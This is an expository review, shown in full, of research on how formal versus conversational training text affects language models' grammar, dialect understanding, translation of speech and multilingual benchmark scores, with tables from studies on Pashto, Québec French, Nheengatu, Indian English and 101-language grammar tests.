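No single register did better than the full mix, but pages that combined two registers did, by less than a point. Deliberate mixtures did better still. The best one combined equal parts of instructions, descriptions, opinion and the pages that both describe and instruct. It scored 47.5%, compared with 46.6% for a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Adding narrative to the best mixture lowered its score to 47.2%, and adding forum text as well lowered it to 46.4%. The team trained only one model on each kind of text, so differences this small could be due to chance.

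The model trained on news scored below the one trained on forum text, even though the tests consist of edited, written English. This result matters for languages whose web text is mostly journalism. But the experiment covers only English, and Myntti and colleagues note that the result contrasts with work by de la Rosa and colleagues on Norwegian.

Most of the nine tests reward written, factual English. MMLU and the two ARC tests consist of exam questions, and the model trained on informational pages did best on them. In HellaSwag, a model picks the right ending to a short passage, and many of the passages come from the instruction site wikiHow. The model trained on instructions did better on this test than almost all the others. SIQA, which covers social situations, is the closest to everyday life, but no model gained more than about 3 points on it during training, so it barely distinguished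 between them.

None of the tests measures whether a model can follow a conversation, understand slang or write a casual message. Myntti and colleagues concede this gap for lyrics, since no test measures poetry, and the same gap exists for forums and speech. The forum model's 43.1% shows that forum text is a fairly poor source of school science, but it doesn't measure how well the model would understand someone who writes the way people do on forums.

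### Testing conversation with real conversation

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Conversational Language Competence in Data-Efficient LLMs*, built tests from recordings of people talking. They trained three small models each for English, French and Taiwanese Mandarin, one on transcripts of speech, one on Wikipedia and one on a mixture. Each corpus had about 10 million words, or 5 million characters for Mandarin. The speech came from sources such as phone calls, film subtitles and parliamentary meetings.

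One test uses discourse markers, short words such as "well" and "because" that link what someone says to what came before. The researchers took real utterances that began with a marker and replaced the marker with another of the same type. In one recording, a speaker says "you should go to new york" and continues "well when they open". The altered version replaces "well" with "oh". A model passes if it gives the genuine version a higher probability. In a second test, the researchers moved a filler such as "uh" or the French "euh" to a random place in the same utterance.

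The models trained on speech beat those trained on Wikipedia in every language and on every task except one, which tested Mandarin markers such as "because" and "but" where one speaker takes over from another. That task had only about 40 examples. The gap was larger for markers of attitude, such as "well" and "oh", than for logical ones, such as "so", which people use in much the same way in speech and writing. In English and French, the mixed models did about as well as those trained only on speech, so a developer would not have to give up written text to get the benefit.

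Wang and colleagues also tested XLM-RoBERTa, a much larger multilingual model that Facebook researchers had trained on a huge amount of web text. It was clearly better than the small models on standard grammar tests but had no strong advantage on markers such as "well" and fillers such as "uh". A large amount of web text therefore seems to teach grammar more efficiently than it teaches the use of these words.

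The test favours the speech models because transcripts resemble other transcripts. The researchers acknowledge that the result may look trivial, but point out that the training and test recordings come from separate collections with different transcription rules. A bigger weakness is that the altered version is often acceptable too. Someone could easily say "oh when they open", so even a fluent speaker would not always pick the original. The test also checks only whether a model recognises conversation, not whether it can produce it.

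*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) compares versions of a 42-million-parameter Spanish cybersecurity chatbot trained first on film subtitles, on web prose, or on a mixture of subtitles, web prose and Wikipedia. All versions then received the same instruction training. The subtitle version did best in all four repeated runs. The web-prose version answered a greeting with text that read like a paragraph from a travel article. The paper concludes that instruction training taught the model the format of a chat but did not change the style it had learned in pretraining. The mixture did worst, unlike in the English and French experiments above. The paper limits its advice to models of this size.

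### Speech to children and the learning of grammar

Researchers often use transcripts of adults talking to small children as conversational training text, because CHILDES, a large public archive, holds them in many languages. In 2021, Huebner and colleagues reported that a model trained on 5 million words of English child-directed speech learned grammar about as well as a model trained on 30 billion words of adult text. Later studies have had conflicting results on whether child-directed speech is better than other text for learning grammar.

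Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, trained small models on 2.5 million words of either child-directed speech or Wikipedia, in English and in French. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, made the same comparison in English, French and German with 2.3 to 4.3 million words. Both used CLAMS, which tests whether a model prefers a correct sentence such as "the pilot smiles" to an incorrect one such as "the pilot smile". Random guessing would score 50%. The table compares models of similar design that learn by filling in missing words.

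| Study and language | Trained on child-directed speech (%) | Trained on Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binyamin and Sulem, English | 58.8 | 50.3 |
| Binyamin and Sulem, French | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| Padovani and colleagues, English | 57 | 63 |
| Padovani and colleagues, French | 59 | 69 |
| Padovani and colleagues, German | 70 | 75 |

The two studies' results agree closely for child-directed speech but differ for Wikipedia. Binyamin and Sulem's Wikipedia models scored no better than guessing, while those of Padovani and colleagues learned a good deal. The amount of text can't explain this difference in French, where the corpora were almost the same size. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Wikipedia sentences are long, averaging about 25 words in English compared with 6 in speech to children, and a small model may need more training before it learns anything from them. If so, the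 advantage of child-directed speech in Binyamin and Sulem's study reflects how easy it is to learn from, and would shrink with longer training.

Padovani and colleagues also checked whether familiar vocabulary had skewed the results. They built a new set of sentences from words that occur in both corpora, half chosen to suit the child-directed speech and half to suit Wikipedia. The models trained on Wikipedia scored higher on both halves in all three languages. In English, they scored 72% on the half suited to child-directed speech, while the models trained on that speech scored 63%. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia's variety forces a model to learn general rules, while repetitive speech lets it rely on memorised phrases.

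Training on child-directed speech helped models with questions, which make up 40% of the English transcripts. On Zorro, a grammar test that includes several types of question, one of Padovani and colleagues' models trained on this speech scored 76%, compared with 69% for its counterpart trained on Wikipedia. This suggests that models learn the constructions that appear often in their training text.

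The models trained on Wikipedia did clearly better on tests of meaning. Binyamin and Sulem gave the models further training on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. In English, the Wikipedia model scored 45.6 out of 100 and the speech model 23.4. In French, the scores were 30.2 and 22.9. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so this test favours the Wikipedia models just as the marker test favours those trained on speech. On another question-answering test in English, the Wikipedia model scored 56.4 and the speech model 38.5. A model trained on the same total amount of text, half from each source, scored 52.0, so replacing half of the Wikipedia text with speech lowered the score by only 4.4 points.

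Adults speak to toddlers in short, simple sentences about the here and now, so these studies provide little evidence about slang or conversation between adults.

### An old encyclopedia against a mixed corpus

In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained the same kinds of models on two very different corpora, first on 10 million words of each and then on 37 million. One corpus was the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The other came from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears. It mixes child-directed speech, dialogue, other transcribed speech and simplified Wikipedia articles.

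The table shows the scores of models with 58 million parameters that learned directly from the text. Guessing gives 20% on object tracking and 50% on the other tests.

| Test | Britannica, 10M words | Mixed corpus, 10M words | Britannica, 37M words | Mixed corpus, 37M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 63.0 | 69.9 | 64.7 | 74.6 |
| Further grammar and dialogue (BLiMP Supplement) | 47.5 | 57.4 | 47.9 | 56.5 |
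| Object tracking | 26.1 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | 50.6 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.2 |

Models trained on the mixed corpus scored higher on BLiMP, a test of grammar, in all 20 comparisons across all model types and two runs with different random seeds. Models trained on the Britannica scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons on object tracking, where a text describes objects moving between boxes and the model must say what each box contains at the end.

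The object-tracking result is less reliable than the grammar result. In a second run, the 10-million-word comparison in the table reversed, and the mixed corpus led by 6.5 points. The researchers also trained models to imitate larger ones trained on the same corpus. At 10 million words, these models scored 37.1% when trained on the Britannica and 14.8%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the mixed corpus. At 37 million words, the gap shrank to about 5 points.

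Models trained on either corpus did little better than chance on world knowledge, probably because both corpora are far too small. Vaira and colleagues suggest that the Britannica helps with tracking because its articles stay on one subject for a long time. Its average document has 1,089 words, compared with fewer than nine in the mixed corpus. The corpora differ in document length, variety and repetition as well as register, and two corpora are too few to separate their effects. The mixed corpus also contains 1.37 times as many tokens, but its models still did better on grammar when the researchers gave both sets of models the same amount of training.

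### Why formal text may teach first-person forms badly

Encyclopedias, like news reports, are written mostly in the third person, so a model trained on them sees few first-person forms. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that first- and second-person forms are less common in written text and so are underrepresented in the data for translation systems.

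The possible damage depends on the language's grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the present tense of "to speak" in three languages.

| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar |
| you (one person) | speak | hablas | talar |
| he or she | speaks | habla | talar |
| we | speak | hablamos | talar |
| you (several people) | speak | habláis | talar |
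| they | speak | hablan | talar |

A Spanish model trained on an encyclopedia might see *habla* ("speaks") and *hablan* ("they speak") thousands of times but hardly ever see *hablo* ("I speak") or *hablas* ("you speak"). An English model trained only on third-person text still learns the form used in "I speak", because "they speak" uses the same one. In Swedish, the problem doesn't arise because verbs have the same form for every person.

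Polish first-person verbs in the past tense mark the speaker's gender, so a woman says *zrobiłam* for "I did" and a man says *zrobiłem*. A chatbot has to choose one form and keep to it when it writes about itself in the past tense, and it has to choose the form that fits the user when it writes a message for them. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) describes this problem and says that measuring how consistent models are would take a separate study of longer dialogues.

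Other features of everyday language are also scarce in formal text. Fillers hardly occur in it, and Wang and colleagues point out that people often remove them even when transcribing speech. Editors take out slang and informal spellings. Tokenizers may make the problem worse, because they split rare forms into pieces that the model then has to assemble. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a grammar test in 101 languages, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) found that models are more likely to choose a wrong verb form when the correct one splits into more tokens.

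One reason to expect a smaller effect is that a model that has seen *hablo* (I speak) and *canto* (I sing) can work out that a regular verb ends in *-o* after "I". It can't work out irregular forms this way. For example, *caber* (to fit) has *cabe* for "it fits" but *quepo* for "I fit", and a model has to have read *quepo* to know it.

Formal text is likely to do more harm in low-resource languages than in Spanish or Polish, because a small corpus contains few examples of the everyday forms that are rare in formal text. If one token in ten were a verb and 1% of verbs were in the first person singular, a corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain 10 million such verbs, while one of 10 million tokens would contain 10,000, spread over all the verbs in the language. Some formal text does contain everyday forms, since novels have dialogue. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports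 that when a model was adapted to Québec French, formal text, especially literature, taught it regional expressions better than informal text did.

There is little direct evidence on whether models handle first-person forms poorly, and some of it suggests they don't. In tests by Jumelet and colleagues, models handled agreement in person better than agreement in number. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 preferred the correct sentence in 91.2% of pairs that tested person and 87.4% of pairs that tested number. The researchers suggest that person is easier because the subject is often one of a few pronouns, such as "I" or "you". But they left out collections of spoken language when they built the test, and the averages combine all three persons, so the results could hide a weakness in the first person.

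*Assessing Linguistic Generalisation in Language Models* (2023) tested whether a Brazilian Portuguese model could supply a subject that fits a given verb. The model was right every time for the third person singular but only 64.1% of the time for the second person singular. That fits the argument about written text, but the second-person form is also rare in much of Brazilian speech, because most Brazilians address each other as *você*, which takes a third-person verb. The paper does not list the first person among the forms that gave the model trouble.

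Among the training experiments, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing first-person language. In some of their English items, one person asks "Should you quit?" and the other answers "No, I shouldn't." The altered version replaces the question with "Should she quit?" The model trained on conversation tended to do better on these items than the one trained on Wikipedia. The items test whether a model can follow who "I" and "you" refer to when the speaker changes. They don't test verb forms, because English verbs hardly change with person.

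Studies of chatbot writing give some indirect support. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared stories, student essays and answers to questions written by people with those written by models including GPT-4o and Claude. The models used "should", "have to" and "can't" less often than people did, but they used "must" and "cannot", which are more common in formal writing, at least as often. The models' overall rates for words of obligation were within the range of published books. Hart and colleagues also cite a study by Yao and Liu, which found that ChatGPT refers to itself less than human authors do in academic book reviews. A corpus of mostly formal text would be expected to produce both patterns, but instruction and preference training could produce them too.

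A translation system for Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Amazon, performed worse on speech than on writing. Trained on legal text, dictionary sentences and school materials, it scored 23 on spontaneous conversation, 30 on the hardest written test and 60 on the easiest, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. When the developers added conversation and other text to the training data, most of the improvement was on speech. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) notes that this comparison does not isolate the effect of register, because the developers added both at once.

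None of these experiments trained matched models on formal and conversational text and then tested them on first-person verbs in a language such as Spanish or Polish. The idea that models don't learn these forms well from formal text is therefore an inference from how models learn and how rare the forms are in writing. Researchers could test it directly with little compute by training two small Spanish models, one on Wikipedia and one on the same amount of conversation, and checking how often each prefers correct forms such as *yo hablo* (I speak) to errors such as *yo habla*, for both common and rare verbs.

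## Adapting a model with formal text and testing it on everyday language

The register experiments above used small models trained from scratch. When developers instead continue training a large model on news, encyclopedia articles and web pages, it is harder to measure whether that text helps with everyday language, because the original model already knew some of the language. Many tests also begin with further training on labelled examples, which can hide the effect of the earlier training.

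### A Pashto corpus of news and web pages

*PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) contains 1.25 billion words of Pashto, an Iranian language with about 60 million speakers. News and general web pages make up 88% of the documents. Rahman continued training XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model from the discourse-marker tests, on 100 million of these words. The model's perplexity on held-out text from the corpus fell from 8.08 to 6.06.

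Rahman then compared the two versions of the model on two tasks, after training both on labelled examples of each. The F1 score rose from 19.0 to 21.0 for finding the names of people, places and organisations in Wikipedia sentences, and went from 94.1 to 94.0 for detecting offensive Twitter posts.

Rahman attributes the difference to register. The corpus contains the same kind of text as the name test, but no social media. It covers 91.6% of the distinct words in the posts, compared with 95.9% of those in the name test. The 3,651 words from the posts that it lacks include colloquial words, informal verb forms and unusual spellings.

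The gap in coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. If 3,651 words are 8.4% of the list, the posts contain about 43,000 distinct words, while the name test contains 2,151. A longer list includes more rare words, so its coverage would probably be lower even if both tests came from newspapers. XLM-RoBERTa also splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so it can still learn from labelled posts what a missing word indicates.

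A rival explanation is that the offensive-post task left almost no room for improvement. *Pashto offensive language detection* (Haq, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses 34,400 posts, 27,520 of them for training. The training posts average 18 tokens each, which makes about half a million tokens of everyday Pashto. Every model is therefore trained on a good deal of social media text before the test, whatever its pretraining corpus contained.

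Haq and colleagues' own results suggest that pretraining hardly matters for this task. Small neural networks that used word representations from a 15-million-word corpus scored between 89 and 93. XLM-RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text, scored 94.0. A Pashto model trained from scratch on the 15-million-word corpus, which included tweets, scored 94.3. That is only 0.3 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa, and the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to register.

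Some of the remaining errors may also be impossible to remove. The first three people who labelled the posts disagreed on 9% of them. At that rate, about 310 of the 3,440 test posts would be disputed, but Rahman's models got only about 190 wrong.

The ceiling alone is enough to explain the lack of improvement, though the register explanation could also be true. A fairer test would train both versions of the model on a few hundred posts, where differences in pretraining are more likely to show. Rahman varied the number of labelled examples only for the name test, and those runs cast doubt on the gain there too.

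| Labelled sentences | F1 before Pashto training | F1 after Pashto training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| 25 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| 75 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 39.4 |

In one experiment, the Pashto training helped only with 50 sentences. In the headline result, which also used 100 sentences, the original model scored 19.0 and the Pashto-trained model scored 21.0. In a third experiment, the scores were 13.0 and 20.6. The original model scored 13.0, 19.0 and 43.4 in three experiments with apparently the same number of examples, and Rahman does not explain why. A gain of two points means little when the original model's score varies this much.

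Rahman also repeated the pretraining without one group of sources at a time. Leaving out Wikipedia, which supplies 0.7% of the documents, roughly halved the name score to 10.3. Leaving out a group of Afghan news sites did not lower it. This fits the idea that the training text has to resemble the test, but each score comes from a single run.

### Formal and informal text in Québec French

A study of Québec French, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, seems to contradict the register explanation, because formal text taught the models regional expressions better than informal text did. It is also better controlled. The researchers continued training nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on exactly 30 million tokens each, using low-rank updates.

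The formal text came from literature, Wikipedia articles about Québec and a newspaper. The informal text came mostly from web forums, with some social media comments and a small amount of transcribed speech. To test regional knowledge, the researchers gave each model 4,633 Québec expressions and asked it to pick the right definition of each from ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A parallel test used 4,938 expressions from standard French.

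| Model | Québec expressions, before | Change after formal text only | Change after informal text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | +0.6 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | +1.4 | −4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.7 | +1.4 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
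| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 |

Adapting with informal text lowered the score of eight of the nine models, and adapting with formal text instead gave scores 5.3 points higher on average. Most of that gap comes from informal text, which lowered scores by 4.0 points on average. Formal text raised them by an average of only 1.2 points, or 0.4 without CroissantLLM, a small French-English model. The two models that started with the highest scores got worse with either kind of text. The unadapted 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher than any adapted model.

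The researchers then varied the mixture for CroissantLLM, the model that had gained most. The table also lists the amount of literary text, calculated from the proportions they used. The reading test consists of yes-or-no questions about passages in standard French.

| Training text | Literary tokens (millions) | Québec expressions | Reading comprehension | Québec perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
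| None | 0 | 27.5 | 56.2 | 17.24 |
| Formal only | 8.8 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 15.63 |
| 75% formal | 6.6 | 33.9 | 40.2 | 15.79 |
| 50% formal | 4.4 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 15.99 |
| 25% formal | 2.2 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 16.30 |
| Informal only | 0 | 28.2 | 38.9 | 23.19 |
| 50% formal, 60 million tokens | 8.8 | 33.8 | 43.5 | 15.67 |
| Whole corpus in natural proportions | about 5 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 15.91 |
| Whole corpus without literature | 0 | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.46 |

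The expression score rises with the share of formal text, but the last two rows show that formality is not the cause. Leaving out literature erased 5.4 of the 6.2 points that the whole corpus had added. Leaving out Wikipedia, which is just as formal and twice as large, left the score unchanged at 33.8, and leaving out the newspaper raised it slightly, to 34.8. Genre therefore explains the result better than register does.

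Doubling the half-formal mixture to 60 million tokens also made no difference. The doubled mixture contained about as much literature as the formal-only one, but the model adapted on it scored about two points lower. The share of literary text seems to matter more than the amount, perhaps because the extra forum text undid some of what the model had learned from the literature.

### What the expression test measures

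In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) took their test expressions mainly from two printed dictionaries, one of Québec expressions and one of proverbs and sayings. One expression is "attache ta tuque avec de la broche", literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", which means to brace yourself. The researchers acknowledge that their collection may contain too many folksy or archaic expressions.

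The literary text is old too, with books dating from 1800 to 1960, according to *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same corpus source by source. Novels from that period are likely to contain the traditional sayings that a dictionary of expressions records, which is also the explanation the nine-model study proposes. The forum posts date from 2003 onwards, and Khan and colleagues describe them as full of slang, much of which such dictionaries may leave out.

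The study's grammar test doesn't measure everyday Québec French either. Its incorrect sentences contain common mistakes listed in official Québec language guidance, including phrases copied from English. A model that had learned how people write on forums might accept more of these, but no model's score moved by more than two points, whichever text it trained on.

So the study shows that old novels teach a model the contents of dictionaries of traditional expressions, but it does not show that they teach a model how people in Québec talk today. Beauchemin and colleagues also collected 171 regional words from websites, such as "tiguidou" (it went very well). These words might be a better check on current usage, but the nine-model study did not use them.

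The losses from informal text are harder to explain. A shortage of traditional expressions in forum posts would explain why the models learned none, but not why they forgot some. The same models improved on the standard French expressions in all nine cases, by 5.0 points on average. Perhaps the forum posts taught them expressions common to all French speakers, and the models then favoured those meanings in the Québec test.

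### How perplexity and averages misled

Perplexity on Québec text gave the wrong ranking of the CroissantLLM versions on regional expressions. The model trained without literature had by far the lowest perplexity, 10.46, but almost the worst score on regional expressions among the adapted versions. The researchers conclude that leaving out literature made the held-out text easier to predict. The held-out text seems to have changed along with the training mixture, because removing about 5 million of 30 million training tokens could hardly cut perplexity by a third on the same text. If so, the perplexities are not comparable. Even on the same text, regional expressions are too rare to affect the average much.

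In one experiment, the researchers replaced part of the half-formal Québec mixture with ordinary French text to limit forgetting. As the replacement grew from none to half of the mixture, the reading score rose from 40.8 to 50.1, while the score for judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 50.8 to 43.1. The average over four general French tests stayed close to 39 throughout, so it did not show these changes. The score for Québec expressions also stayed the same, so the reading score recovered without a loss there.

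A developer who tested only in standard French would also be misled, because the models' scores on standard expressions rose after training on informal text while their scores on regional expressions fell.

The reading scores fell under every mixture, but they need caution. The researchers tried these mixtures only on CroissantLLM, and the test has 178 questions, half with the answer yes and half no. The score averages the F1 for the two answers, so guessing would give about 50 and always giving the same answer about 33. The original model scored 56.2, only a little better than guessing. The versions adapted without added ordinary French scored between 35 and 46, worse than guessing, probably because they had started to favour one answer. That is a fault, but the lower scores may reflect how the models answer questions more than how well they read.

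The study used one set of training settings for all models and never updated all of a model's parameters, so larger models might gain more with a different method. It also tested only understanding, so it does not show whether any of the nine models would write more like someone from Québec.

### Conversation in Nheengatu translation

The translation system for Nheengatu, the Amazonian language discussed in the previous section, provides a more direct test of everyday language because its developers evaluated it on transcripts of spontaneous conversation. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* describes how they adapted an existing multilingual translation model with pairs of Portuguese and Nheengatu sentences. This training differs from continued pretraining but raises the same question about register.

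The developers trained the first version only on written text. They then added 3,408 sentence pairs, of which 1,156 were transcribed conversation. The conversational pairs made up 9% of the sentence pairs in the new training set and less than 4% of the Nheengatu words. The table shows the overlap scores, out of 100, before and after this addition.

| Test | Before the addition | After the addition |
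|---|---|---|
| Conversation, into Nheengatu | 23.1 | 46.8 |
| Conversation, into Portuguese | 22.8 | 49.8 |
| Brazilian constitution, into Nheengatu | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Dictionary sentences, into Nheengatu | 60.7 | 60.0 |

Translation of speech improved by 23.7 points in one direction and 27.0 in the other, while translation of written text changed by less than a point. The developers had kept the two speakers in the test conversations out of the training data, so the model had not simply memorised how they talk.

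The other 2,252 new pairs were dictionary examples and school texts, which may also have helped. But if the dictionary examples had produced the gain, the score on dictionary sentences would probably have risen too. Spelling is a larger problem, because Nheengatu has at least four written traditions and the transcribers of the conversations used a fifth. Some of the gain may come from learning their spelling, which the model needs both to read the transcripts and to match the human translations. The test is also small, with 116 turns that average about four words.

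Short conversational turns cause errors that more text may not fix. The system translated *asu* ("I went") as "I go", and the right tense depended on earlier conversation it could not see. A version with twice as many parameters did no better at translating speech into Nheengatu.

The developers also tried tagging each conversational sentence, which raised the speech score by 2.3 points and lowered the legal score by 0.7. When they left the tag out, the speech score fell to 26. A system serving the public would therefore have to detect the register of every message correctly, and they decided not to use the tag. Glossary hints had a similar trade-off. In the larger version, they raised the score on legal text by about half a point but lowered it on conversation by about one.

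### Understanding a dialect and writing it

None of these tests measures whether a model can write in an everyday variety. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in English. The study continued training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including those of India, Nigeria and Jamaica.

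They then gave the models instruction training, using either standard English answers or the same kind of answers after a program had rewritten them with features of Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, they used three preference training methods to make dialect features more likely.

The researchers measured understanding with tests such as detecting sentiment and sarcasm in posts from Britain, India and Australia. Continued pretraining and instruction training caused most of the changes in these scores, and some scores fell. Qwen's sarcasm score rose from 37.5 to 42.8 after continued pretraining, while Gemma's fell from 34.4 to 12.5. Preference training usually changed the scores much less.

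To test writing, the researchers asked the models 25 casual questions, such as what makes a good breakfast, and used a program to count dialect features in the answers. For Indian English, the count was close to zero in the original models and stayed there after the continued pretraining and after ordinary instruction training. It rose sharply only when the instruction examples contained Indian English. Gemma then wrote, for instance, "I am understanding" where standard English has "I understand". About 38% of the answers from models trained for Indian English had at least one such feature, compared with 10% for Northern British and 3% for Australian English.

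Native or near-native speakers broadly agreed. Excluding ties, they judged Llama's answers after dialect instruction training to be more dialectal than the ordinary version's in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British, but only 48%, about chance, for Australian English. Only two people judged each variety, and the published rates of agreement between them are lower than these percentages allow. For Indian English, the two judges could have differed on at most 14 of the 25 pairs, so they must have agreed on at least 44%, but Painter and colleagues report 28%. At least one of the figures must be wrong or measured differently.

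A lack of conversation in the training text does not obviously explain the difference between understanding and writing. Painter and colleagues describe their source, the International Corpus of English (ICE), as mostly formal and semi-formal, but its published design calls for 300 spoken texts out of 500 for each variety, including 90 face-to-face conversations and 10 phone calls. They discarded about half of the raw text during cleaning, so the mixture they used may have differed from that design. A simpler explanation is that 20 million tokens are very few beside the trillions in a large model's original corpus, and that instruction training then taught the models to answer in standard English.

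The opposite happened with the tiny Spanish chatbot in the previous section, which learned only one style in pretraining and kept it after instruction training. A large model has learned many styles, so instruction training may mainly determine which one it uses.

Rewarding dialect features directly did not solve the problem. One preference method scored highest on the reward measure, an estimate of how many dialect features an answer contained. But with this method Qwen wrote only 0.87 recognisable features per 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.34 after dialect instruction training alone, and the judges did not consistently find Llama's answers more dialectal.

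### Which outcomes depend on the register of the text

The register of the training text seems to matter most when a test depends on particular words or spellings, as translation of transcribed speech does. How closely the training text resembles the source of the test matters more than whether it is formal. Zheng found the same when adapting a model to Maltese, Manx and Uyghur. The model recognised names better after training on Wikipedia, and labelled parts of speech better after training on general web text.

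The register of the pretraining text matters less when developers can train the model further on many labelled examples in the right register, as with the offensive Pashto posts. Including informal text in pretraining also doesn't guarantee a gain. For *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, Znotins (2026) trained five models on a corpus whose sources included more than a billion words of tweets and news-site comments. Only one of them beat all earlier models at judging the sentiment of tweets, and the best earlier model had trained on filtered web text. The people who labelled the tweets agreed only about 70% of the time, so this test may have left little room for improvement.

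Register had little effect on grammar in the Québec study, probably because formal and informal varieties share most of their grammar and the models had already learned the standard language. That may not hold for diglossic languages such as Arabic, where everyday grammar differs much more from formal grammar.

How a model writes depends at least as much on its instruction examples as on its pretraining corpus. A developer who wants a chatbot to reply in everyday Pashto would probably need everyday Pashto in both.

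## How released models score across languages, dialects and registers

The strongest models' lag outside English depends heavily on the task. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved about 89% of a set of school arithmetic problems in six varieties of Arabic. But *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models scored only 43 to 53 out of 100 in an August 2026 test of Saudi expressions and customs.

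Neither study reports English scores for comparison. MGSM, the usual benchmark for comparing languages, has 250 school arithmetic problems that people translated from English into ten other languages. Takase and Honda ran it on four open models, the newest from 2025. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in eight of the languages.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Thai | Telugu | Bengali | Swahili |
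|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 87.2 | 86.4 | 64.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 58.0 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.6 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 92.4 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 88.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the gap between the English and Swahili scores shrank from 30 points to 21, and the Telugu score rose 26 points. GPT-5.4's results in Arabic suggest that gaps on this kind of problem have kept shrinking.

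### Arithmetic and knowledge of a place

MGSM is a language-agnostic benchmark because the answer to a math problem is the same in every language. Cultural-knowledge benchmarks test knowledge of the life and history of the people who speak a language. Takase and Honda's results for Japanese show how much scores on the two kinds of benchmark can differ.

| Model | Arithmetic in Japanese (%) | Translated exam questions in Japanese (%) | Knowledge of Japan (average of three tests) |
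|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 28.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 76.0 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | 60.4 | 30.2 | 67.4 |

Qwen is about ten times the size of Sarashina, a Japanese model, and scores twice as high on the exam questions, but it has less knowledge of Japan. The comparison of adapted Japanese models found that scores on translated tests rise with total training, because arithmetic learned in English carries over, while knowledge of Japan depends mostly on the amount of Japanese text. A developer can therefore report steady progress in Japanese even when the model's knowledge of Japan hardly changes.

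Models can struggle with cultural questions even in a language with plenty of text. *LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) tests models on 20 languages of Indonesia, including Indonesian. One task asks for the likely cause or effect of an event that depends on local customs. On the original Indonesian questions, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored about 95%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

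A test's format can also hide a gap between languages. Aji and Cohn asked models the same questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, models did nearly as well in some small languages as in Indonesian, but without it they did much worse. The researchers suspect that a model can answer a "who" question by picking a person's name from the passage, even if it does not fully understand the question.

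### Grammar in 101 languages

In a broader comparison, Chen and Jumelet (*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, October 2026) tested six model families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on MultiBLiMP, the grammar test from the earlier section on register. The test pairs a correct sentence with one that has a wrong verb form, so guessing would score 50%. They grouped the 101 languages by the amount of text each has in Common Crawl. The table shows scores averaged over the largest model of each family.

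| Text in Common Crawl (tokens) | Number of languages | Base models (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| 10 million or less | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

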